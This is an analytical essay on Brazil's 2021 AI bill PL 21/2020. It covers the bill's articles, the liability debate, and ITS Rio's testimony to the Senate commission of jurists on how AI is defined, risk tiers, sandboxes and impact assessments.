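# ITS Rio on PL 21/2020, the AI bill passed by Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in 2021

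## The bill Brazil's Chamber passed in September 2021

PL 21/2020 was a ten-article bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that set out principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the National Congress, passed it on 29 September 2021 and sent it to the Senate, where it stalled. The Senate later wrote its own, longer bill, PL 2338/2023, and passed it on 10 December 2024, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. Shortly before that vote, a Senate committee approved a report declaring PL 21/2020 moot, so the 2021 bill never became law.

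The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio (ITS Rio), a research institute that studies the social, legal, cultural and political effects of information technology, was among those who commented on the bill. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes it as a non-profit civil association modeled on an independent think tank. The institute also argues for public policies and company practices that protect privacy and freedom of expression, according to Global Network Initiative's *ITS Rio joins GNI*.

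Fabro Steibel, the executive director of ITS Rio, has a doctorate in communications, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel*. Carlos Affonso Souza is a director of ITS Rio and a professor of law at the Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ), according to the Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza*. The staff list on ITS Rio's *Tiago Bahiense* page also includes Christian Perrone, a jurist with a doctorate from UERJ and a Fulbright researcher at Georgetown.

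The institute commented on the bill while it was in the Senate. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the Chamber's bill and two others, and the commission took evidence from outsiders. Steibel raised two objections to PL 21/2020 with the commission, Souza praised the bill's Article 7, and the institute sent a written submission.

### How the Chamber passed it

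Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, introduced the bill on 4 February 2020. His text, which was stricter in places than the one the Chamber passed, is reprinted in the annex to a technical note by Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research and training organisation. It defined an "AI impact report", in which a system's developers and operators would describe its life cycle and their safeguards against its risks, and would have let federal, state and municipal governments ask for these reports to be published. Its principle of non-discrimination referred to the "impossibility" of using AI for discriminatory ends.

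Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná, was the rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill to the house. She replaced the whole text with a substitute. It dropped the impact reports, as the law firm TozziniFreire pointed out in its briefing *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The substitute also removed Bismarck's references to labour rights and reduced the non-discrimination principle to "mitigation" of the possibility of discriminatory use.

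Canziani presented her substitute on 28 September, according to ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), a statement of support from the software industry association and fourteen other bodies. The Chamber voted the next day under the urgency procedure, which brings a bill to the floor ahead of the usual committee stages. Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) shows Canziani delivering her opinion on the bill during that session.

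*Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Silva, Pita and Costa, 2022) attributes the Chamber's haste to rivalry with the Senate. In Brazil the house that passes a bill first also gets the last word, because the bill returns to it after the other house amends it. A more restrictive Senate bill, PL 872/2021, had already reached the Senate's floor agenda. Advisers to the Frente Digital, a cross-party caucus on the digital economy, told the three researchers that the Chamber sped up PL 21/2020 to pass it before the Senate could pass its own bill. Canziani became the caucus's chair the month after the vote. The chapter also documents the caucus's close ties to technology companies. An institute that industry executives fund and lead advises the caucus, and the head of Google in Brazil opened the ceremony at which Canziani took over. These ties are evidence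 that the companies had access to the caucus, but they don't show who wrote which clause of the bill.

The Workers' Party (PT) first asked for a postponement, but its deputy Leo de Brito withdrew the request and announced a vote in favour, as Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reported that day. The Chamber passed the bill 413 to 15. The left-wing PSOL was the only party to oppose it. Its leader, Talíria Petrone, acknowledged that the text had improved. But according to The Rio Times, she said the subject deserved more hearings and a longer debate, like the one that preceded Brazil's civil rights framework for the internet.

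Deputies also rejected two amendments from the PT. One would have required an impact study, open to the public, before anyone developed a high-risk AI system. Congresso em Foco describes the other as a mechanism for users to take part in preventing discrimination, while TozziniFreire describes it as diversity measures in public administration.

### The ten articles

Article 2 defines an AI system. In CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*, it is a system based on a computational process which, from objectives that humans choose, can "learn to perceive, interpret and interact with the external environment" and make predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article gives machine learning, systems based on logic or knowledge, and statistical methods as examples, and excludes automation that only follows pre-defined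 parameters and cannot learn. The examples and the exclusion fit together badly, because an old-fashioned expert system, which applies rules its programmers wrote, seems to fall under both.

Most of the aims in Article 3 are economic, such as competitiveness, productivity and a place in global value chains, but they also include inclusive development, better public services and the environment. Article 4 lists fifteen "foundations", ranging from human rights and data protection to free enterprise and "freedom of business models". One is self-regulation through codes of conduct, and a company could cite such a code as an indication that it complied with the law.

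Article 5 sets out eight principles, some of them worded as goals or recommendations. AI systems "shall seek" beneficial results, and developers and operators are recommended to look for unlawful biases and mitigate them. Those responsible for a system must document their internal management process and answer for the system's results, but within the limits of their participation and of the technology available. Transparency comes closest to an enforceable right. People may learn that they are communicating with an AI system, who operates a system, and, only where there is a potential for "considerable" risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria behind it. (The other English version, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020*, has "relevant" risk.) Trade secrets limit all three. The last principle allows the use of copyrighted material to train AI as long as this does not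 affect the normal exploitation of the work.

Under Article 6, government was to write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. Each sector's regulator was to handle AI in its own field, so the health regulator would handle health AI. Any intervention had to be proportionate to a system's concrete risk, weighed against its benefits and the risks of doing the same job without AI. Government had to consult the public and study the regulatory impact before making new rules. It should use flexible techniques for low-risk systems and could request information about safety measures for high-risk ones.

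Item VI of the same article, the most contested, requires rules on the liability of those who develop and operate AI to be based on fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), an injured person must prove intent or negligence as well as damage. *Promoting irresponsible AI*, an opinion piece on the website of the German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that represents only its authors' views, argues that this would put compensation out of reach, since few victims can reconstruct what went wrong inside an autonomous system. A group of jurists also wrote to the Senate against the clause. According to Silva and colleagues' summary of the letter, the clause would also weaken the incentive to take precautions, because companies could deploy poorly analysed systems at very little risk to themselves.

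The objection is serious, but some versions overstate it. Silva and colleagues write that consumers, too, would have to prove intent or fault, but paragraph 3 of Article 6 makes the agent liable in consumer relations regardless of fault, to the extent of its participation in the harm. The opinion piece's main example is someone police arrest after a facial recognition error. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies liable for damage their agents cause, and fault matters there only when the state tries to recover the money from the individual responsible. The fault rule would therefore have mainly affected people outside both exceptions, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening system, or the arrested person if they sued the software supplier instead of the state.

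It is also unclear what item VI would have done on its own. It is in a list of guidelines for future regulation, and the law firm TozzininFreire read it as an instruction about the content of later rules. The critics read it as the default regime from the day the law took effect. The wording fits the law firm's reading somewhat better, but a court with no later rule to apply might well have adopted the critics' reading.

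The remaining articles are less contentious. Article 7 requires all levels of government to promote AI through research investment, training and teacher education, and to encourage instruments such as regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company can test a product under supervision and adapted rules for a limited time. Article 8 makes sectoral bodies responsible for applying the law, monitoring risk management, establishing "rights, duties and responsibilities" and recognising self-regulatory institutions. Article 9 reserves AI legislation to the federal level. Article 10 delays the law's entry into force by ninety days.

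The bill lacks several provisions that readers now expect in AI laws. It doesn't list prohibited or high-risk uses, and it uses the phrase "high risk" without defining it. It gives no authority general responsibility for AI, and it contains no penalties. Penalties were also absent from Bismarck's original text, as FGV (2022), a technical note on that text, points out under a separate heading.

### A wrongful refusal of credit

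Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application because its AI system has confused her record with someone else's. Her first obstacle would have been Article 2, because the law would not have applied if the bank used a fixed scorecard that never learned from new data.

If the credit-scoring system did learn, the applicant's right to know that she was dealing with AI still didn't apply, because it covered only direct communication, such as with a chatbot. She could have learned who operated the system, but she already knew that it was presumably the bank. If a refusal of credit counted as a considerable risk to fundamental rights, she could also have asked for the system's general criteria, though the bank could have claimed that some were trade secrets. None of the bill's ten articles gave her an explanation of her own refusal, a human review or a correction of the record. Brazil's 2018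 data protection law, the LGPD, already let people request information about automated decisions that affect their interests, as the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung piece notes. The piece raises the concern that the bill would narrow that right, but Article 4 calls for harmony with the LGPD, and nothing in the bill repeals that law.

She would have done better on compensation than the debate over item VI suggests. A bank's customer is ordinarily a consumer, so under paragraph 3 she would not have had to prove fault, though she would still have had to show the damage and its cause. Because of the wording about each agent's participation, she might also have had to work out how much of the mistake was the bank's and how much was a credit bureau's or a software firm's. (The national association of credit bureaus signed the manifesto in favour of the bill.) She would have depended on the financial regulator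 for supervision, and on whatever rules it chose to write.

Most of what she could have used was already in Brazilian law before the bill. People who think existing law was adequate can count this in the bill's favour, but for those who disagree, it is nearly the whole case against the bill.

### The dispute over the light touch

Commentators call this kind of law light-touch, meaning that it imposes few binding duties and the state intervenes only where it must. Canziani defended this approach by arguing that technology keeps changing. She told The Rio Times that the Chamber was trying to build "a principled law that promotes the use of technology" with people at the centre of the debate. On the floor, she added that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and the concept of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and that failing to vote that day would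 hold back investment. In Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), she called 2021 a moment of transition, before ChatGPT, and maintained that other laws, such as the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code, could deal with liability.

Data Privacy Brasil objected that the bill consisted almost entirely of principles, which have little binding force and leave the state without a means of coercion. It accepted that principles can guide developers and help citizens make demands while institutions gain the experience to write more specific duties. It also found Bismarck's text more developed on competitiveness than on fundamental rights. It proposed keeping the principles, requiring an impact report for high-risk systems with a minimum procedure set out in the law, and creating a council with members from several sectors of society. Its note predates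 the substitute and so does not assess the final text. The Chamber moved further from the group's position by dropping impact reports, the one instrument in the bill that Data Privacy Brasil had welcomed and wanted to strengthen.

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung paper was based on the final text. It compares the bill with the LGPD, which prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, whereas the bill refers only to mitigating that possibility. The paper also rejects the comparison with Europe, because the EU's proposal put strong restrictions on high-risk systems while the Brazilian text, in its reading, treated risk as a mere recommendation. Its argument here is stronger than Canziani's, since Article 6 borrows the idea that regulation should follow risk but leaves out the classification and duties that make the idea work in the European proposal. The paper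 goes too far on transparency by implying that the bill requires it only in cases of high risk. That threshold applies only to the general criteria.

Changing technology is a decent reason to keep technical detail out of a statute. It explains much less well why the bill had no penalties and no supervisor, because a general law can have both. The LGPD is itself full of principles, and Brazil has a data protection authority to apply it. The manifesto from ABES and its allies made a better argument for that part of the design, which was that Brazil already had solid institutions and little money, and so needed neither a new authority nor specific sanctions. Whether that was right depends on what the existing regulators would have done with Article 8, which they never got to apply.

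Silva and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the bill severely, praise its copyright exception for helping research. They disclose that one of them, Marina Pita, had worked to get the exception into the bill.

### The commission of jurists

The Senate did not take up the Chamber's text as it stood. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president created a commission of 18 jurists, with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva as chair and Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur. Its members included Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil. According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission was to help prepare a single substitute for three bills: PL 21/2020, the rival PL 872/2021, and PL 5051/2019, an earlier Senate bill of principles. It could therefore propose a different kind of law.

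The commission began work on 30 March and held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and on 12 and 13 May 2022. More than fifty people spoke, on twelve panels, for over thirty hours. At least five signatories of the industry manifesto sent speakers, as did several civil society groups. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge whom Bismarck had thanked on the floor after the 2021 vote, appeared on the panel about principles. The commission also received 102 written submissions.

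Steibel spoke on the first panel, about what a law on AI should regulate, alongside Loren Spíndola of ABES. The commission's report lists Steibel as the representative of ITS Rio. Souza spoke on the twelfth and last panel, about codes of ethics, impact assessments, sandboxes and other regulatory tools for innovation. The report lists his affiliations as UERJ and ITS Rio.

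## Fabro Steibel's two objections to the bill

Steibel was the first outside expert to address the commission. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the commission's chair, Villas Bôas Cueva, put three questions to the opening panel on the morning of 28 April 2022. He asked which concept of AI suited a law, and whether the law had to spell it out. He also asked whether to regulate the technology from its conception, its concrete uses, or the risks that automated decisions pose to individuals. His third question was what a legislator should do while the technology was still immature.

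Steibel attended in person and had fifteen minutes. He mentioned several posts, including an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a seat on the national data protection council, but presented his proposals as ITS Rio's contribution. In his slides for the session, *Dois axiomas para regulação de AI no Brasil* (2022), he objected that PL 21/2020 defined AI as a genus rather than by its species, and that it regulated everything the same way, without a scale. He proposed a remedy for each problem and called the remedies axioms, though both are policy proposals that a reasonable person could reject.

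ITS Rio made both points again in writing on 10 June, in *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios* (2022), which came out of a partnership with the Berkman Klein Center and the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society at BI Norwegian Business School. Christian Perrone, ITS Rio's head of law and government technology, sent it with an e-mail in the name of all three institutions, but the document presents the contribution as ITS Rio's. Much of the document is an annotated reading list, with a few paragraphs of recommendations under each of the commission's four themes.

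### Defining AI by its techniques

In Steibel's terms, AI is the genus and techniques such as machine learning are the species. He wanted the law either to leave AI undefined or to define it and name the techniques covered. His model was the European Commission's 2021 draft AI regulation, in which Article 3 gave a short general definition that referred to a list of techniques in Annex I. Techniques not on the list fell outside the regulation. Steibel thought this was right for technologies that did not yet merit regulation, and said it would protect innovation, especially low-risk innovation and future inventions.

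Steibel compared defining AI with drafting the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 civil rights framework for the internet. People agreed on what a computer network was when Brazil wrote that law, but they had disagreed about what AI is for at least thirty years, and he doubted they would agree soon. In June ITS Rio added that a single definition tends either to cover more than the legislator wants, such as ordinary automation, or to miss systems that matter. A list in an annex would also be easier to update.

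Steibel also said that the bill's first version borrowed from the OECD's model of an AI system but misread it, because it defined the agent and the system and left out the data and the data model. He told the jurists that this was like imagining Fabro without everything Fabro knows. He acknowledged that a later version had fixed the mistake. Article 2 of the bill the Chamber passed does refer to the processing of data and information, so his complaint did not apply to the text before the Senate.

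His main objection also fits that text less well than his slide suggests. Article 2 already names species in its three groups of examples, and Annex I of the European draft had the same three in nearly the same words. The Brazilian list was open, since a system could use such techniques "without being limited to them", while the European list was closed, though the Commission could amend it. An open list only gives examples, so a developer could not have used it to show that the law did not apply. Steibel could fairly have objected to that. But even the closed list left out very little of what people call AI, because it included "statistical approaches".

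Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais who spoke right after Steibel, had the opposite worry. He said that without a broad definition, the law could not deal properly with every system that threatens fundamental rights and would leave dangerous gaps.

TozziniFreire Advogados (2022), which wrote to the commission on the same day as ITS Rio, defended the bill's wording on another ground. PL 21/2020 was meant to be a law of principles, so a general definition marked out its subject well enough, and technical progress would soon overtake a more detailed one. As a defence of PL 21/2020 I think this mostly works, since

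 an over-broad definition does harm only in proportion to the duties that depend on it, and this bill imposed few. It is a weaker defence for the stricter kind of law that the commission was free to propose. There, however, Steibel's second axiom would do much of the work of his first. If duties depend on a system's risk, a harmless system can fall under the definition and still owe nothing.

The European Union ended up with roughly that arrangement. The AI regulation it adopted in 2024 kept the tiers of risk but dropped the list of techniques. Article 3 now defines an AI system in one general sentence, based on autonomy and the ability to infer outputs from inputs, and Annex I lists EU product legislation instead. Steibel had recommended the annex as the draft's great innovation, and the legislators who worked on it longest gave it up, though that doesn't prove him wrong. In a comparative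 report on AI regulation, ITS Rio (2024) also used a single broad definition, of a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives, though a definition that works for a research report may not work for a statute.

A list of techniques is also hard to reconcile with another recommendation in the June submission, that the law regulate the effects of technologies and not the technologies themselves. ITS Rio argued there that many existing rules already deal with effects like those of AI, so the new law should concentrate on what is unique to AI. But a woman wrongly refused credit suffers the same harm whether the bank used a learning system or a fixed scorecard, and a list of techniques might cover only the learning system. ITS Rio could reply that the list would set the law's outer boundary and that effects would determine the duties inside it, but the law would still not cover the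 woman if her bank used a scorecard.

### A scale from prohibition to encouragement

Steibel accepted that any AI law would apply to some uses and not others. His second objection was that PL 21/2020 did not build this distinction into its structure. He again turned to the European draft, where he found four categories.

- **Prohibited practices.** His example was facial recognition for public security.
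- **High-risk systems.** These would need safeguards such as certification, which an authority could revoke. He put biometric identification and smart toys here, and said that the risk was high but did not call for a moratorium.
- **"Some AI systems".** He found this category vague and described it as basically the use of personal data in certain circumstances.
- **Small-scale providers and users.** Here he placed AI that offers benefits instead of risks, which the state would encourage with public databases, easier access and cheaper documentation.

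The first two tiers match the draft fairly well, although its ban on police use covered only real-time biometric identification in public spaces and had exceptions. The other two match it less well. The draft's rules for "certain AI systems" required transparency, such as telling people that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Its help for small-scale providers depended on the size of the company, not the risk of the product, so a start-up with a high-risk medical system would have received the help and still had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A tier of uses that the state promotes was thus largely Steibel's own idea. It was central to his argument because he wanted a scale that separated what the law should prohibit from what it should encourage. He said Brazil's data protection law had drawn on both ideas, but people mostly talked about its treatment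 of risk.

Steibel wanted Brazil to make a "total" adaptation of the contents of the European tiers. He said the list of techniques reflected the European market, and that scientists and academics might have to rewrite it because Brazil's software industry was distinctive, especially in open software. He also thought the risks differed. Police use of facial recognition was a different question in a country where racism was more structural, and one of his slides linked to an article in the magazine *piauí* about algorithms and everyday racism. He suggested encouraging AI in agriculture, which had a need linked to the climate and countless possible uses for the technology. (*O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* (Steibel, 2025), a set of slides on the Senate's replacement bill, also includes agribusiness in a table of Brazil's largest industries.) He left open which uses belonged in which tier, and did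 not ask the jurists to ban police facial recognition in Brazil.

ITS Rio did not ask for a ban in June either. It contrasted a chatbot, which can do some harm to its users, with live facial recognition in public spaces, where the potential harm is much greater. It thought a risk scale like the European one might best combine the protection of rights with incentives to innovate, and noted the EU's view that some risks could justify a precautionary ban.

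This objection is stronger than the first. Under Article 6, the government was to act in proportion to concrete risk, but the bill did not define levels of risk. A company could not have known its product's level until a regulator decided, and regulators in different sectors could have decided differently. Even TozziniFreire Advogados, which defended the definition and asked the commission to delete two of the bill's three transparency duties, wanted rules that distinguished activities by risk, not sector.

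### Too much about risk, or too permissive?

Steibel told the jurists that PL 21/2020 was "very much designed" to deal with risks. He suggested that one of its inspirations was an MIT exercise in which a driverless car must hit either a child or an elderly person. He thought this framing was important but might leave out innovation. For contrast, he had opened with a picture of a robot that used at least three kinds of AI, none of them very risky and all in need of investment.

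Other critics found the bill far too permissive. Paulo Rená, a researcher at the internet and society institute IRIS, listed weak principles, little normative force, a harmful liability regime and no means of oversight or impact analysis in *Fundamentos e Princípios*, his slides for a panel that same afternoon. In the institute's written submission, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) criticized the principles of non-discrimination and neutrality specifically for having little normative force. Data Privacy Brasil had raised a similar objection before the Chamber's vote, and Oliveira Neto, in a later dissertation at the University of Brasília, criticized the bill for relying too much on self-regulation.

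The same text can support both readings because Steibel looked at the subjects the bill covers, while the others looked at what it could force anyone to do. Several of its principles concern harms such as discrimination and bias, and Article 6 repeatedly directs regulators to consider risk, but a company that ignores all this faces few consequences. A firm selling software that predicts when soybeans need water would be subject to the same eight principles as a firm selling face-matching software to the police. The first could not be sure how much documentation and bias checking the law requires, and the second would need no certificate and face no penalty. Steibel's complaint applies best to the first firm and Rená's to the second, and a scale of risk would have helped with both.

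Steibel nonetheless overstated how much the bill neglected innovation. Most of the aims in Article 3 are economic, and Article 7 is entirely about promoting AI. ITS Rio itself recommended two of Article 7's items to the commission in June. Steibel's description better fits Bismarck's original text, which provided for impact reports. He mentioned that the bill had gone through several versions, but did not always make clear which one he was criticising.

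ITS Rio also wanted the law to include measures that were largely missing from PL 21/2020, so it was not simply asking for less regulation. In its submission's section on impacts, it compared AI to electricity, which changed cities, homes and industry all at once, and recommended that the law cover a system's whole life, from conception and research through development and deployment to constant monitoring afterwards. It also wanted the law to consider how developers govern the data they use, personal or not, both in training and in operation. On rights, ITS Rio asked for transparency suited to the context and for some control by the individuals and groups affected.

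The submission is less clear about discrimination. ITS Rio wrote that many countries look at AI's impacts in terms of non-discrimination and diversity, but that in Brazil it would be important to see them in terms of socioeconomic progress. For public services, it explicitly wanted inclusion in addition to non-discrimination and diversity. For the private sector, the submission does not specify whether socioeconomic progress was meant to supplement these concerns or replace them.

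### The charge of haste

By June 2022 Steibel had also published an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review Brasil*, "A regulação de IA está afobada no Brasil" ("AI regulation in Brazil is rushed"). ITS Rio included it in the submission's reading list as consistent with his testimony, and described it as an account of the limits of the bills then in Congress. According to ITS Rio, the article covers the concept of AI, the category of "AI agents" and its relation to the data protection law, civil and criminal liability, and the consequences of AI regulation for the debate between data protection and public security.

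*A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos* points out that the bill created the "AI agent" as a legal figure, which here does not mean an autonomous program. The question is how far this agent is responsible for what a system does autonomously. The data protection law also has "agents", the controllers and operators of personal data, so a company could have held one role under each law. Public security is a sensitive subject because the data protection law mostly does not apply to it, which leaves police facial recognition with few rules. ITS Rio's description gives the article's subjects but not Steibel's conclusions, so it does not show that he joined the jurists who opposed fault-based liability. He did not discuss liability in his testimony.

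Others shared the view in his title. Rená complained that the Chamber had allowed little participation, and quoted Brazil's national AI strategy on the need to take enough time over regulation. Almeida told the first panel that lawmaking on AI was slow in other countries but had become worryingly fast in Brazil. ABES and its allies had argued the opposite in their 2021 manifesto. They said that some of them had followed the debate for years, that public hearings had helped it mature, and that the country was ready for a law. They had a point about AI in general, but the Chamber voted on Canziani's substitute a day after she presented it, so even people who had followed the debate for years had little time to read the text.

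ITS Rio was not among the twelve guests at a Senate debate on the rival bill PL 872/2021 on 16 July 2021, according to Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021). The earliest comment on PL 21/2020 found from anyone at ITS Rio, including Steibel, Perrone and co-founder Ronaldo Lemos, is Steibel's testimony in April 2022, though the Chamber's 2021 hearings may contain an earlier one. The institute had already worked on AI policy. It contributed to the government's consultation on a national AI strategy, which opened in December 2019, and published a survey of other countries' strategies in 2020. In 2021, Steibel and Perrone wrote a book chapter on how AI can discriminate against people or exclude them.

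## Carlos Affonso Souza on the bill's tools for innovation

Carlos Affonso Souza, speaking by video on 13 May 2022, praised one of PL 21/2020's provisions for promoting innovation. Fifteen days earlier, Steibel had told the jurists that the bill was mostly designed to deal with risks. Souza appeared for both UERJ and ITS Rio but, unlike Steibel, did not present his remarks as the institute's contribution.

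The provision, item VII of Article 7, directs government to encourage regulatory instruments that promote innovation, such as sandboxes, impact analyses and self-regulation by sector. Souza liked that the bill's wording connected regulation with the innovation it should lead to. He praised nothing else in the bill and did not discuss fault-based liability, the definition of AI or the lack of penalties, so his testimony is neither an endorsement nor a rejection of the bill.

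### How the three instruments work

According to Senado Federal's transcript of the hearing, the other panellists explained the instruments in more detail than Souza did. Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer studies, said the regulator also learns from a sandbox by watching how the companies perform, and may use what it learns to write general rules. Brazil's central bank, securities commission and insurance regulator had all used sandboxes. James Görgen of the Ministry of Economy added that the regulator should choose participants by objective criteria, limit the trial's scope, and keep its duty to prevent harm. Taking part should not lead a company to expect that the adapted rules will last.

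A sandbox therefore needs an existing rule to relax. Norberto Andrade, who led Meta's global policy on AI governance, told the panel that sandboxes operate within existing legislation. Where there is none, he recommended "policy prototyping", in which companies apply a draft rule to their own products and report whether it is clear and workable before it is enacted. PL 21/2020 imposed so few duties that a sandbox could have suspended little in the bill itself. It would have had to relax other rules, such as those on lending or medical devices, and only the regulators of those fields could have agreed to that.

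Bruno Magrani, president of Zetta, an association of financial technology companies, had a more practical doubt about sandboxes. Regulators usually admit companies through a call for applications and a selection process, so only a few get in, and he thought this procedure itself discouraged innovation. He preferred the central bank's "proportional regulation", under which an institution with very small transaction limits does not need authorisation. This resembles Steibel's scale of risk, but it measures the risk of a financial institution rather than an AI system.

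"Impact analysis" can mean a regulatory impact analysis, in which government estimates the effects of a rule it is considering, or an algorithmic impact assessment, in which the people who develop or use an AI system document its likely effects. Souza mentioned both, but most of his argument concerned AI systems. That makes his praise a little generous, because Canziani's substitute had dropped the AI impact reports in Bismarck's text. Under item VII, government was at most to encourage such assessments, and no company had to carry one out.

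Mattiuzzo thought the main advantage of an assessment was that the information has to come from the developer, who knows the system, while a regulator would spend a lot of public money finding out the same things. But assessments are expensive, so she wanted a criterion for deciding which systems had enough potential impact to justify one. Ricardo Campos, who teaches law at the University of Frankfurt, was worried about a two-person start-up or a small rural hospital. He suggested a private agency with state support that would take on the preliminary risk reports of small start-ups. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, objected to any leniency about the risks themselves, since a high risk is high whoever creates it. Campos's proposal could meet this objection if the agency did the reports properly, because the risks would still be assessed even though someone else would pay for it.

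Self-regulation usually means that the companies in a sector agree on a code of good practice. Magrani gave an example from Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. When someone sends a payment, the recipient's institution may retain the sender's Pix key, and if the key later leaks, it is unclear which institution should notify the customer. Zetta had started a working group with the central bank to settle such questions. Mattiuzzo pointed out that codes are generally not binding, and that much depends on whether companies expect the authorities to consider compliance when deciding on sanctions. In "regulated self-regulation", the law sets criteria and procedures and companies write the detailed standards. Vieira maintains in slides on this model that it still requires the state to act and to threaten sanctions. PL 21/2020 would have let sectoral bodies recognise self-regulatory institutions,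 but it contained no sanctions.

### From ethical charters to impact reports

Souza's case for these instruments started from two decades of internet regulation in Brazil. One lesson he drew was that not every new technology needs a new law. He wanted government to be able to choose different instruments for different sectors and moments. He still hoped the discussion would help build a legal framework for AI, along with a wider set of regulatory measures.

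His other lesson was about who takes part. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (*Comitê Gestor da Internet*, or CGI) brings together government, business, academia and civil society, and Souza cited its resolution on principles for internet governance as a product of this tradition of shared participation. He thought the tradition mattered within Brazil and had earned the country recognition abroad.

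He said foreign experience could inspire Brazil, but a tool designed for one society may work badly in another, a concern he took from Chinmayi Arun, who directed Yale's Information Society Project. An application that does not run on cheap phones is of little use to most Brazilians. An imported system can also reinforce inequality or cause new kinds of harm. A public body that buys one may come to depend on the supplier, because the supplier understands the system and the officials who use it do not.

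This warning also applies to regulatory instruments, though Souza did not apply it to them. The algorithmic assessment in his main example was adapted from a Canadian form, and sandboxes also came to Brazil from abroad.

For the last step, on principles, Souza showed the jurists a chart from the Berkman Klein Center that maps the main ethical charters for AI and their themes, such as privacy, accountability, non-discrimination and human control. Companies, governments, universities and civil society groups had been publishing such charters for at least five years. He thought the charters had been worthwhile, but that by 2022 it was time to put their principles into practice. Governments could do so through national strategies, and organisations through impact reports.

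According to Souza, an AI impact report should map the technology's benefits, identify the values and interests at stake, and address reliability, safety and transparency. Above all, it should identify the risks. He added that the analysis must be able to change the tool. For example, an assessment might find that a benefits agency's fraud detector wrongly flags people who share an address, as many poor families do. If the agency has already signed the contract and cannot alter the model, the report only records the problem. To meet Souza's condition, the assessment has to come early, and someone with authority over the system has to read it.

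This argument is slightly at odds with his praise for the bill, because PL 21/2020 was itself largely a list of principles. Item VII was one of the few provisions that named a way to apply them, but it only directed government to encourage the instruments, without specifying who should use them or when.

### The São Paulo Metro

Souza's main example came from public procurement. He argued that, besides regulating, the state can set an example and shape the market through what it buys. He cited a project in which the São Paulo Metro wanted AI to help maintain its tracks, and distinguished it from the Metro's well-known controversy over facial recognition.

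According to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), sensors, including high-definition cameras on trains, would monitor the rails, and image-processing software would help engineers decide where to intervene. Track failures had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption in four years, affecting about 460,000 passengers. That is less than eight hours a year, a modest problem for one of Latin America's largest metro systems.

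No product on the market met the Metro's needs, so it could not simply compare prices. It used a technology order (*encomenda tecnológica*), a procedure under Brazil's Innovation Law that lets a public body commission something that does not yet exist and may not work. The buyer publishes a request for proposals with a matrix of the risks that could make the project fail, then awards the contract. The Metro formed a multidisciplinary team and consulted potential suppliers. It also had an independent board of specialists to assess the risks and reduce the gap in knowledge between buyer and seller. This addresses Souza's worry about dependence on suppliers fairly directly.

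The Brazilian Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, part of the Forum's network, added an algorithmic impact assessment to these documents and described it as the first in Brazil. Görgen, whose ministry sat on the centre's executive committee, told the panel that the assessment is a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels of risk. Its questions cover, among other things, how vulnerable the users are, whether the system replaces human decisions, how hard its decisions are to explain, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether it uses personal data.

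The example demonstrates the procedure well because the assessment came before the purchase, when it could still affect what the Metro bought. But Langevin, Fassio and Pigot (2022), in *AI Procurement in a Box*, reported that the Metro was still preparing to buy the tool that May. Souza was therefore describing a promising process before anyone could know whether it would produce a working system or whether the assessment would change that system.

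The case was also easy. A camera that checks rails for cracks makes no decisions about passengers, so several of the most important questions in an assessment hardly arise. Facial recognition in the same stations would have been a much harder test.

The Metro did not need PL 21/2020 either. It used the Innovation Law, and the assessment followed a recommendation in the national AI strategy. This supports Souza's point that new technology does not always need new law, but it weakens the case for item VII, because public bodies could already use the instruments the item encouraged. Their reluctance to use them seems to have been the larger obstacle. Four years later, Rafael Fassio, a São Paulo state attorney who co-wrote the account of the Metro project, reported in *The Brazilian Innovation Procurement Framework* (2026) that 99.6% of Brazilian tenders were decided on price alone, partly because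 officials fear a challenge from oversight bodies.

Procurement also covers only part of the state's AI. The World Economic Forum cited 44 AI tools in the Brazilian public sector from a 2020 survey by Transparência Brasil. Government bodies had built at least 33 of these themselves, and another five came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutes. The Forum's paper therefore recommended impact assessments for systems that governments build as well as for those they buy.

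### Who would run the sandboxes?

ITS Rio took up Souza's theme in its submission of 10 June. It recommended exploring item VII and the item after it. It also advised regulators to run sandboxes jointly, because one AI product often falls under several authorities, and pointed to British arrangements as a model. For example, an AI system that helps hospitals ration beds might concern both the health regulator and the data protection authority. ITS Rio also wanted room for sandboxes that cross national borders. It thought the law should recognise and support these possibilities but did not need to regulate them in detail.

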